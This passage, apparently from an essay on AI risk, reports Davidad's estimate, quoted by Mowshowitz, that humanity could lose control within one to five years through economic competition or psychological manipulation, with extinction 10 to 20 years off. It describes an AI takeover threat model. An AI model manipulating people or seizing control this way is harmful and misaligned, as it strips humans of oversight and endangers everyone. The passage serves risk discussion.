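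People could pass that point long before anyone died. Mowshowitz quotes the researcher known as Davidad, who estimated in early 2025 that humanity might permanently lose control within one to five years, through economic competition or psychological manipulation. Davidad estimated that extinction was further off, at 10 to 20 years, because robots are hard to build. By these estimates, people would live for at least five years after losing any realistic chance of regaining control, and many might still have jobs.
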